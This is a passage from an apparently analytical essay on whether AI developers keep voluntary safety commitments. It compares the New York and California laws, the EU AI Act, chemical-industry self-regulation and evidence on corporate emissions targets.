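New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it requires the same safety frameworks as California's law. Developers can therefore still decide much of what they promise. The main addition is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which oversees the law and can issue rules. If those rules specify what a framework must contain, companies will have less room to weaken their own promises.

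The future of both laws depends partly on the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A legal duty can therefore also weaken when its backers lose power, although a company cannot remove it by changing its own policy.

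The European Union combines a voluntary code of practice with binding law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code gives them a way to show they are doing so. Williams and Freund explain that the code's safety and security chapter fills in the details of these requirements. Companies that sign it write a safety framework, give it to the EU's AI Office and keep it up to date.

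A company that weakens its framework in Europe still has the underlying duty to reduce risks. The AI Office can assess whether the revised version is adequate, while California's law mainly requires the company to publish the change and explain it. The European rules therefore protect better against a company that openly rewrites its own promises, provided that the regulator is willing to challenge the company's judgement.

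The AI Act allowed the European Commission to fine these developers from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The record is still too short to judge how the Commission will use this power. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million. If delaying a model would cost the company €1 billion, even the certainty of that fine would not be enough by itself to make delay worthwhile, although the Commission can also restrict a model's sale.

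Regulation can end a pledge as well as reinforce it. The companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) intended them to last only until regulation took over, so a signatory could now argue that state laws have replaced part of its pledge. If those laws demand less than the company promised, it could be left with a weaker obligation that is easier to enforce.

### Chemical companies and emissions targets

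Companies in other industries are in one respect a closer comparison to AI developers than armed groups are, because they also make voluntary promises while competing for customers. The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members of the industry's main trade association had to adopt common rules on safety and pollution.

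King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used US government data on toxic releases to follow about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, if they polluted more than their peers, were large or had well-known names. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was evidence that they improved more slowly.

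Membership resembles that of the landmine Deed. Large armed groups were more likely to sign the Deed, and Geneva Call concentrated on groups that had used mines, so both studies had to deal with a selection effect.

The better landmine estimate suggests that signing the Deed reduced mine use, which conflicts with the Responsible Care result. One possible reason is that the Deed allowed outside inspections, while Responsible Care in its early years had neither independent checks nor explicit penalties. Its members could benefit from the industry's improved image without spending much on their own plants. Most AI pledges have been closer to Responsible Care than to the Deed. But the landmine estimate is tentative, so the two results may conflict less than they appear to.

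Climate targets provide better evidence on whether companies keep promises with deadlines. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, published in Nature Climate Change, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020, using the companies' disclosures to find out what happened to each target.

| Outcome of the 2020 target | Companies | Share |
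|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 61% |
| Missed | 88 | 8% |
| Disappeared from the company's disclosures | 320 | 31% |

Excluding the targets that disappeared, 633 of 721 companies, or 88%, kept their promise. Counting those targets as failures lowers the share to 61%. Even 61% may overstate the companies' effort, because the pandemic reduced many companies' emissions in 2020. Some companies may also have chosen targets they expected to reach without doing much, which would be consistent with the pattern of AI developers making promises that require little of them.

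Jiang and colleagues found that companies received better media coverage and environmental ratings when they announced their targets. But when companies missed the targets, they found no significant reaction from investors and no significant change in media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals on the environment. This is the reverse of what would have to happen for concern about reputation to make companies meet their targets.

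The ELN's mass kidnappings in Colombia provoked a public reaction that its own members regarded as disastrous. The victims were identifiable, and the whole country knew what had happened. A missed emissions target, by contrast, has no single victim and may take up one line in a long report. A skipped AI safety test is like the missed target until something goes wrong. It may then have identifiable victims and draw public attention, as the kidnappings did.

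Leading AI developers receive much more attention than most of the 1,041 companies in the climate study, so their pledges are less likely to disappear unnoticed. California requires developers to publish and justify changes to the frameworks its law covers, which should reduce that risk further. But the companies that missed their climate targets faced no measurable penalty even when their disclosures showed the failure, so publication will help only if someone is prepared to act on it.
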